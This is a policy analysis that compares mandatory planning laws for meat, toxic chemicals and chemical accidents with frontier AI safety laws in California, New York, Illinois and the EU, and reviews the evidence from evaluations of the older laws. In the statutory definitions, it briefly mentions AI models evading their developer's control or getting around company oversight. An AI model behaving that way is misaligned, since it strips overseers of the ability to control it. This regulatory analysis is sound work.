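# What evidence on mandatory planning laws implies for frontier AI safety and security laws

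## What a planning mandate is and why AI laws resemble one

A planning mandate is a law that requires firms to study the risks of their own operations and write a plan for controlling them, but lets the firms choose the equipment and methods. Governments have imposed such laws on meat plants, chemical works and factories that use toxic substances. California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and the European Union has rules of its own. California's law, the model for the other two, dates from September 2025. Illinois's governor signed the latest on 6 July 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Researchers have studied the record of the older laws, while the AI laws barely have one yet.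 Whether the older record is a good guide to the AI laws depends on how these laws work.

### Three places to put a rule

A firm plans, acts and produces outputs, some of which harm other people. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by which of these three stages it targets. For example, the United States has used all three types of regulation to control contamination in meat. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat plants, estimated in the mid-1990s that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year.

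For a long time the agency worked mostly at the acting stage. It fixed exact combinations of cooking time and temperature for many products and required plants to get its approval for their blueprints and equipment, according to FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), the rule that overhauled the system. Such rules are technology standards, which prescribe the equipment or method a firm must use. They are clear and easy for an inspector to check, but they suit some plants much better than others. In its proposal *Performance Standards for the Production of Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1996), FSIS conceded that its step-by-step procedures often ignored differences between plants, and that small plants paid more per unit for the same mandatory process because they had less output to spread the cost over.

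A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm. The 1996 overhaul introduced one for *Salmonella* that slaughter plants and makers of raw ground meat had to meet. Such a standard works only if someone can measure the result. Laboratory tests can detect *Salmonella*, which inspectors could not do by their traditional method of judging carcasses by sight and smell.

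The remaining option is to regulate the planning. A planning mandate is a law that requires a firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for them, without prescribing the equipment or the result. Coglianese and Lazer named this approach "management-based regulation"; earlier writers had called much the same thing "enforced self-regulation" or "process-based" standards.

The main attraction of a planning mandate is that a firm usually knows its own processes better than any official does. But Coglianese and Lazer are explicit that this knowledge doesn't give the firm a motive to use it for the public's benefit. Sometimes the firm's interests and the public's overlap, as when a food company that becomes known for making its customers ill would soon go out of business. Where those interests don't overlap, the regulator has to supply the motive, and much of the later argument about planning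 mandates concerns how to do so.

A government can combine instruments. FSIS required hazard plans and set *Salmonella* limits in the same rule, intending to use the bacteria counts to check whether the plans were working.

### How a hazard plan works

The plan FSIS requires is called HACCP, for "hazard analysis and critical control points". The agency phased in the requirement by plant size, starting with plants of 500 or more employees in January 1998 and ending with the smallest in January 2000.

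A plant begins by drawing a flow chart of each process and listing the hazards that could arise, such as bacteria, chemical residues, parasites and foreign objects. The current regulation, *Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires it to plan only for hazards that are "reasonably likely to occur". This means hazards that a prudent plant would control because they have happened before or could reasonably occur in that type of product.

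Next the plant chooses its critical control points, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. For cooked chicken, cooking in the oven is one. Each control point gets a critical limit, a maximum or minimum value that the process must meet. In an FSIS example, an imaginary "Establishment X" cooks its poultry at 155°F for 16 seconds, which is enough to cut *Salmonella* ten-million-fold, as the proposed performance standard required. The plant writes that time and temperature into its plan as critical limits. Its limits for cooling are 80°F within an hour and a half and 40°F within five hours.

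The rest of the plan covers how the plant will keep to those limits. The plant writes down how and how often it will monitor each control point, and it records the actual readings rather than just checking a box. It also decides in advance what to do when a reading is outside the limit. If a batch leaves the oven at 150°F, for example, the plant has to find and eliminate the cause, bring the oven back under control, take steps to prevent a repeat, and keep any unsafe product off the market. It also has to verify that the plan works and reassess it at least once a year.

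A responsible person at the plant then signs the plan, which under the regulation means that the plant "accepts and will implement" it. FSIS does not approve plans beforehand, but it can read the plan and the records, take its own samples and watch the work. If a plant lacks an adequate plan or breaks the HACCP rules, the agency may treat its meat as legally "adulterated".

So HACCP contains both a planning duty (do the analysis and write the plan) and a follow-through duty (do what the plan says). A law can impose the first without the second. Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, after public alarm over a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn. The act requires factories to track their toxic chemicals and plan how to use less of them, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). But factories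 do not have to carry out the plan. US law on chemical accidents, by contrast, requires facilities to write an accident-prevention plan and implement it. Anyone comparing planning mandates needs to know which duties each one contains, because Massachusetts factories and meat plants must both have a plan, but only the meat plants must follow it.

### The AI terms

An AI model like the ones that power chatbots is, in practical terms, a huge collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so AI laws treat their theft as a hazard in its own right.

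Legislators use the computing power spent on training as a rough proxy for what a model can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law calls companies that train such models frontier developers and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming "systemic risk" from general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

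These laws define catastrophic risk more narrowly than people do in conversation. In SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time falls outside the definition, even if it harms many people in total.

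A frontier AI framework is a developer's written plan for managing these severe risks. Companies created such frameworks before any law required them. Since 2023, several have published documents on how they evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. These policies typically name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The name also changed during the drafting of California's SB 53, from "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

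### Why the AI laws belong to this family

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Writing the framework is a planning duty, and implementing and complying with it are follow-through duties. Much like HACCP, the law fixes the topics a framework has to cover and leaves the substance to the company. The parts of the framework also match those of a HACCP plan fairly closely. The assessment of dangerous capabilities corresponds to the hazard analysis, the decision to release a model to a control point, and capability thresholds to critical limits. The procedure for critical safety incidents (the serious events that a developer must report to the state) resembles corrective action.

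The resemblance is weakest in how limits are set. A meat plant must design its critical limits to meet any performance standard that FSIS has set, and microbiologists can say how many bacteria survive 16 seconds at 155°F. SB 53 sets no public standard for the threshold, so the developer decides what level of capability counts as dangerous, and nobody has a table that converts a test score into a probability of catastrophe.

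California could have chosen a different kind of rule. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models, which is close to a technology standard (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A performance standard might cap the share of dangerous requests that a model fulfils in an official test. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that both kinds of rule suit AI badly. They say the technology varies too much and changes too fast for officials to prescribe its design, and its harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outsider to monitor. They recommend management-based regulation, with a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Their argument covers all AI, from film recommendations to self-driving cars. Frontier developers are a much smaller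 and more uniform group, so the point about variety doesn't necessarily apply to them.

SB 53 could instead be classed as a disclosure law. "Transparency" is in its title, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents it as a choice of transparency and disclosure over control. Disclosure laws can change how firms behave. When Congress made companies report their toxic releases from 1986, some managers were shocked to learn that they ranked near the top of the national list of polluters, and they began cutting emissions. Coglianese and Nash call this a welcome side effect of a law whose main purpose was to inform people. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish disclosure from management-based regulation by purpose. They consider a reporting rule an elementary form of management-based regulation if it aims to make managers attend to their firm's harms. The full form adds plans and procedures.

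By that measure, SB 53 is a planning mandate with a large disclosure component. A developer that publishes a strict framework and then ignores it breaks the law even if it openly admits doing so, whereas a pure disclosure law would allow this. But the statute only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and the duty to follow a vague framework requires little of the developer.

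Licensing differs from a planning mandate in that the firm must wait for government approval before it acts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a version for AI in which regulators would eventually approve particular training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. SB 53 does not require official permission for any training run or release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as one in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

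Liability makes a firm pay after harm has happened. It may well prompt careful planning, but it leaves the firm to decide whether to plan. Under a planning mandate, a firm without a plan violates the law even in a year when nothing goes wrong. Critics of SB 1047 objected to the new liability it would have created, and SB 53 moved away from that approach. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes SB 53 as a law that applies before harm occurs.

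### When a finding about factories applies to AI

Two laws of the same type can have different effects, so a finding about factories supports a claim about AI developers only if the mechanism that produced it is present in both.

A finding about one planning law may not transfer to another, even if the statutes match word for word. Suppose that factories used fewer toxic chemicals after a state made them plan. One explanation is that managers had never thought it worth searching for savings, and found costly waste once the law forced them to look. If so, the result carries over to AI only if safety planning also uncovers savings. Or suppose that a meat plant keeps to its HACCP plan because a federal inspector is on the premises, since the law requires continuous inspection of meat processing plants. SB 53 puts no inspector inside an AI company. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal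 Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Four tests help to tell the cases apart: conditions, incentives, checking and measurement. The first is whether officials can neither prescribe good methods for the industry nor measure its results cheaply, since theory favours planning mandates under those conditions. The second is what a firm gains from planning honestly and loses by planning for show. The third is whether anyone outside the firm can tell a sound plan from a poor one and learn whether the firm follows it. The fourth is whether anyone can later measure if the plan has failed. Bacteria counts can show this for a hazard plan, but a law against catastrophes needs a measure other than the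 number of catastrophes.

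## What the California, New York, Illinois and EU rules require

Two of the four sets of rules are already in force. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's rules on the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them against newer models a year later, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its duties to write a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm comparison.

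The state laws share most of their wording. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois then copied its definitions. The EU's rules are in two documents. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes a few broad duties on every company with a model in the top tier, and a voluntary code of practice details how a company can meet them. The code's Safety and Security chapter is the part that resembles the state laws.

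| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (Article 55 and the code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later for newer models |
| Who must plan | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
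| Must they publish the plan? | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | A summary, where necessary |
| Must they follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they signed the code |
| Must it be adequate? | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | Yes |
| Who receives it? | The public | The public; a state office may also require a copy | The public; the auditor sees the full text | The EU's AI Office, in full |
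| Does anyone approve it? | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to write a plan

New York and Illinois use California's two tiers of frontier developer and large frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together earn enough revenue, so a lab that earns little itself can still qualify through its parent company.

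The text of SB 53 in the legal database AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require only large frontier developers to write a framework. Smaller ones must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses name only large developers, so it isn't obvious how a state would punish a small one that ignored these duties.

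New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which is a weak limit for a product that people use over the internet. The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

The EU's lower threshold may eventually cover more companies than the code's drafters expected. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote that they had assumed it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. California's legislators also expected their threshold to become outdated. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after,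 whether to update the definitions so that they still identify the models at the frontier.

### What goes into the plan

The state laws all require a framework to cover the same ten topics. Four of them (capability thresholds, safeguards, deployment decisions and incident response) have counterparts in a meat plant's hazard plan. The other six are more about how the company runs itself: use of published standards, use of outside assessors, framework updates, protection of unreleased model weights, internal governance, and management of risks from using models internally.

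Under that last topic, the laws also cover models that the public cannot yet use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

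When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The EU code is more specific. For each systemic risk, a company has to define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The company then describes the safeguards each tier would require. Unlike the state laws, the code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

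When a company compares a model with its tiers, it has to leave a safety margin. The code gives reasons a margin might be necessary: testers may miss some of what the model can do, the model may improve after the test, or users may get around the safeguards.

A separate Model Report covers the individual model. In it, the company argues in detail that the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, can interpret the results for itself.

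### Describing a plan, following it, and having a good one

A law on safety plans can require a developer to describe its approach, to follow it, or to have an adequate one. Suppose a developer tests how much a model helps with making a biological weapon, and has a rule against releasing any model that scores above 60%. A duty to describe its approach requires the developer to write down the test and the rule. A duty to follow its approach prohibits it from releasing a model that scores 70%. A duty of adequacy also requires a sensible limit and a test that measures the danger, so a developer could breach it while following its plan perfectly.

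The state laws contain the first two duties. On the duty to describe, California and Illinois require a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's wording looks more demanding. An official could use it to reject a framework made of generalities, although it is hard to know how much weight a court would give those few words.

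All three laws require a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, and they penalize failure to comply. They also prohibit the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. So a company that released the 70% model and then knowingly told the public that it had kept to its framework would face two charges, one for breaking the framework and one for the false statement.

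None of the state laws contains a general duty to have adequate safeguards. One of the ten topics the framework must cover is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before a deployment. This requires the developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards and then to carry out the review, but it doesn't set a standard the safeguards have to meet. The California legislature did write that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but this appears in the act's opening findings, which impose no duties.

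California's attorney general could therefore sue the developer for releasing the 70% model, but probably not for choosing 60% as the limit. On the face of the text, the developer could also raise the limit to 80% and release the model before announcing the change, though it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does place some limit on how empty a framework can be, because it requires the developer to publish a "compliant document" and directs courts to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes.

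The EU code contains all three duties. Companies that sign it commit to "implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework", and the framework must be "state-of-the-art". A signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again before going ahead. Once a model is on the market, the company must check its framework at least every 12 months for "Framework adequacy" and "Framework adherence", which are the code's names for the second and third duties.

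Under the EU rules, the company writes the criteria for what counts as acceptable and makes the first judgment of whether it meets them. It must also justify the criteria to the AI Office, which can challenge the justification. A Californian official who thought a developer's threshold reckless could cite no clause of SB 53 against it.

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans, though nobody certifies them. This is nearly the opposite of Massachusetts, where factories need a certified plan but don't have to follow it. The food rules are closer to the EU code because an inspector can reject a bad hazard plan. An evaluation of the food rules could therefore overstate what SB 53 can achieve, since part of their effect may come from the inspector's power to reject plans.

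### Who sees the plan and who can object to it

In the US states, the framework's main audience is the public. Developers post it on their websites and may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require them to send it to any official. In Illinois, the outside auditor will have access to the unredacted version.

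The EU does nearly the reverse. Companies give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and publish a summary only where necessary.

No regulator approves the plan under any of the four regimes. The EU code requires the company itself to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers only the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Both states charge large developers for the cost of running the law, and they can use the statement to contact and bill them. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

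To penalize the more serious violations, the state attorney general has to bring a civil action. Private citizens cannot sue under these provisions. The laws set maximum penalties per violation but no method for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that ignores its framework for six months has broken the law once or many times.

The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026, but the 3% ceiling remains in the European Commission's *Article 101*, which is based on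 the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### What force the EU code has

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing is voluntary. In its published answers to questions about the code, the Commission says that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet the ones they already have.

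Those obligations come from Article 55, which requires companies with systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The obligations bind a company whether or not it has signed anything. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard (an official technical standard) must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55, EU AI Act*), which the Commission then assesses.

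So the code is an optional way to meet requirements that bind every company. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way. Its list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to find its own way to meet the transparency and copyright rules.

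It is less clear how much protection a company gets by signing the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that adheres to it complies with the Act. But Article 55 uses that phrase for harmonised standards, and the Commission says only that signatories can use the code to show that they comply.

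Because the code is voluntary, it binds companies to their own frameworks less directly than California's law does. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company for infringing the AI Act, and breaking a framework would be evidence of an infringement, perhaps strong evidence, but not an infringement in itself. The Commission can also fine a company that withholds or misstates information, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The EU has a stronger rule than California on the quality of plans, and the size of the possible fine may make up for its less direct rule on following them.

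### How New York's law changed

New York began with something close to an adequacy duty. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill, S. 6953-B, that prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That rule concerned the model itself, so a developer could have broken it while fully following its safety and security protocol. The bill also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

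Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 only after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a second bill that rewrites the first. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with a new one that mostly uses the wording of California's law. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployments and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, while the final version uses California's definitions.

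New York's law still provides for more supervision than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, will administer the law and can write rules to implement it, including rules, specifically mentioned in the act, requiring developers to send it their frameworks or share other plans and protocols. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over frameworks. However, New York's article lacks the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws.

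### What could still change

New York's law is the easiest of the three to tighten without a new statute, because it gives the office rulemaking power. The office could require more information from developers if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. It is less clear whether the office could require better safeguards, because the act authorises rules to implement its provisions, and those provisions don't say how good safeguards must be.

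The larger uncertainty in the United States is whether federal law will displace state planning duties. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. A month earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins note that the review is voluntary. An order of that kind doesn't displace a state's planning duty, though a federal statute could. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

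The states also let compliance with federal rules count toward compliance with their own. California and New York can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as theirs. A developer that meets those rules satisfies the state's reporting duty but must still meet its framework duties. In Illinois, a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the entire act, but that standard must include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

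Official accounts of how the laws are working will arrive slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing annual summaries of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries are due to start a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. In the EU, companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

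## What evaluations of planning mandates found

The evidence on the older planning mandates is strongest for toxic chemicals, because factories release them constantly and report the amounts every year. It is weaker for food poisoning and chemical accidents, and weakest for rare disasters, the kind of harm the AI laws target.

### Toxic chemicals

In the early 1990s, fourteen US states implemented laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested these laws by comparing plants in those states with plants in the other states, using a sample of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the public database to which plants have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s.

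Bennear compared changes in plants' releases rather than their levels. Suppose a plant in a planning state cut its releases by 50,000 pounds while a similar plant elsewhere cut its releases by 20,000 pounds over the same years. She would attribute only the extra 30,000 pounds to the planning law. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both plants equally, such as a recession or a national change in technology.

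Plants in the planning states cut their releases more than plants elsewhere. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less of a pollutant instead of treating it afterwards. After Bennear controlled for other factors, the extra cut in releases was about 30%, according to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 report by an expert committee. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* gives her result in pounds, with plants under the laws cutting nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

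The effect may not have lasted. The National Academies report that after six years, plants in the planning states no longer showed any statistically significant improvement. Plants may have made the cheap changes first and then run out of them, in which case the early cuts could still be in place. Managers may instead have stopped taking the exercise seriously. The committee cites research suggesting that planning turns into paperwork at some firms, which people in the offshore oil industry call "pencil-whipping". The effect may also have continued but become too small or too variable for the data to detect. A law is worth much more if its early gains persist, but we can't tell from the six-year result whether these did.

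Bennear's result doesn't fit well with what some experts had predicted. At a conference that Coglianese and Nash organised, several participants argued that the benefits of planning should come late, because information takes time to reach the engineers who design products and processes. On that view, the largest cuts would come when a company next redesigned a production line.

### What else could explain the fall in releases

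Public disclosure is an alternative explanation for Bennear's result, since the release database embarrassed some companies into cutting pollution. Disclosure alone can't explain the result, because plants in every state had to report, but it may have had more effect in some states than others. A state with active environmental groups is more likely to pass a planning law, and its residents are also more likely to read the pollution figures and complain.

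Plant managers may also have cut releases because they feared stricter rules. In Massachusetts, for instance, industry negotiated the planning law to avoid bans on chemicals. Managers there had a reason to use fewer toxic chemicals whether or not they found anything useful while planning.

A third possibility is that the states helped factories cut pollution. Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, studied 38 state pollution prevention programmes, using 7,157 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003. She identified six programme elements: technical advice, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for failing to report. None of these is a duty to plan, yet average releases fell by 11.5% to 12.4% when a state adopted a programme, and advice and outreach were the most successful. If the planning states also gave their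 factories more advice than other states did, some of Bennear's 30% was due to the advice.

The effect in Bui's study was much larger in states that adopted a programme early (24%) than in those that adopted one late (5%). The early states offered advice and grants far more often, while the late ones used fees and penalties more, so the difference may be due to the measures the states used rather than the timing.

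*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) is a later version of the same research and estimates the effect at 11% to 15%. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence. Subtracting Bui's 12% from Bennear's 30% would not isolate the effect of planning, because the two researchers studied different plants. Bui left out any plant that stopped reporting, which would exclude a factory that had eliminated its toxic chemicals.

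Bui's figures also show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted a programme than before, over three times the reduction she attributed to the programme itself. Releases were falling anyway as technology, output and other regulations changed. Her estimate that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 cut releases by 65% to 76% has the same weakness, because the act applied everywhere at once and she had no unaffected plants to compare with. The later version replaces this estimate with one for federal grants to the states, where each $100,000 was associated with a fall in releases of only about 1% to 1.5%.

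Researchers who compare total pounds could also credit a planning law with cuts that the federal Clean Air Act required. Chemicals regulated under the act make up about half of all reported releases by weight, as Bui and Kapon point out, and the standards for them usually vary by industry and by state. Even researchers who try to exclude these chemicals can go wrong, because the database labels them badly. All 17 chemicals in one federal reduction programme fall under the act, but the database marks only two of them as such.

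Some errors could also make planning look less effective than it is. Bui and Kapon found strong evidence that know-how spread between plants in the same industry, including across state lines. If plants in planning states passed on what they learned to plants in other states, those plants would have improved too, and Bennear's comparison would understate the benefit of the laws.

Plants also report these figures themselves, and Bui notes that regulators cannot check their accuracy. She found that filing fees tended to raise reported releases, possibly because plants counted more carefully, not because they polluted more. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so its reported total can drop sharply when its use falls just below that amount. This is partly why it is important to know whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals, which Bennear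 tested.

Separate evidence indicates that source reduction works. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues examined 334,000 source reduction projects at 21,550 facilities. They compared each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, and then with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect.

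This supports the second step in the chain from planning to pollution, in which planning leads to projects and projects cut releases. But it also makes a 30% cut look large. If the effects of projects compound, a plant would need two to four more average projects on each chemical than plants elsewhere to achieve it. Either planning prompted unusually effective projects, or something besides planning contributed.

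Studies of looser programmes have often found smaller effects. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers that began in 1998 and that about 300 firms joined. Those firms reduced their pollution compared with 1992, but much of the improvement came before the programme began. Another study surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities, including some whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system, a set of internal procedures for planning and tracking environmental work. Managers at those facilities reported more progress than others on energy use, recycling and spills, but there was no significant difference on other measures. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the effects of such programmes range "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". Most of these programmes were not legally binding, so they are a poor guide to how well a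 legal duty works.

### Food poisoning

The evidence on food hazard plans is much less developed than the evidence on toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer reported at least some initial decline in foodborne illness after the federal rules took effect. The National Academies cite this finding but repeat the original warning against concluding that the rules caused the decline.

Cases of illness are hard to use as an outcome because people also fall ill from food that they undercooked at home or that a restaurant left out too long, and a meat plant's hazard plan can do little about either. *Salmonella* counts at the plant are closer to what the plan controls. FSIS required the largest plants to comply with its meat rule two years before the smallest, so an evaluator could compare bacteria counts at the two groups during that gap. This would be a fairer test than a before-and-after comparison,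 though large and small plants differ in many other ways.

Even a good result from such a test would be hard to apply to a law that only requires plans, because the meat rule also set *Salmonella* limits. If contamination fell, the cause might have been the plans or the plants' efforts to stay within those limits.

### Chemical accidents

Two US agencies require chemical plants to assess their risks and develop procedures to prevent accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its rule in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its own in 1996.

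Damage claims fell 40% over roughly the ten years after OSHA's rule, according to insurance industry data reported by Coglianese and Lazer. This is the most encouraging number in the literature on accidents, but it has no comparison group because the rule applied nationwide, leaving no similar American plants without it.

Several other things could have reduced claims in that decade. The EPA's rule arrived partway through the decade. The chemical industry also adopted its own safety code, Responsible Care, around the time Congress was debating the new requirements. And the legislation followed a run of accidents. Thousands of people died at Bhopal, India, in 1984, and American plants had more than a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have been comparable disasters, as Coglianese and Nash recount. Legislators tend to act after a bad period, which is often followed by a better one even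 if nothing changes. Insurance claims also depend on how much cover companies buy, not only on how many accidents they have.

In Bui's pollution data, other causes accounted for about two-thirds of the raw fall in releases. There is no reason to expect the same proportion for chemical accidents, but her result is a good reason not to credit OSHA's rule with the full 40%.

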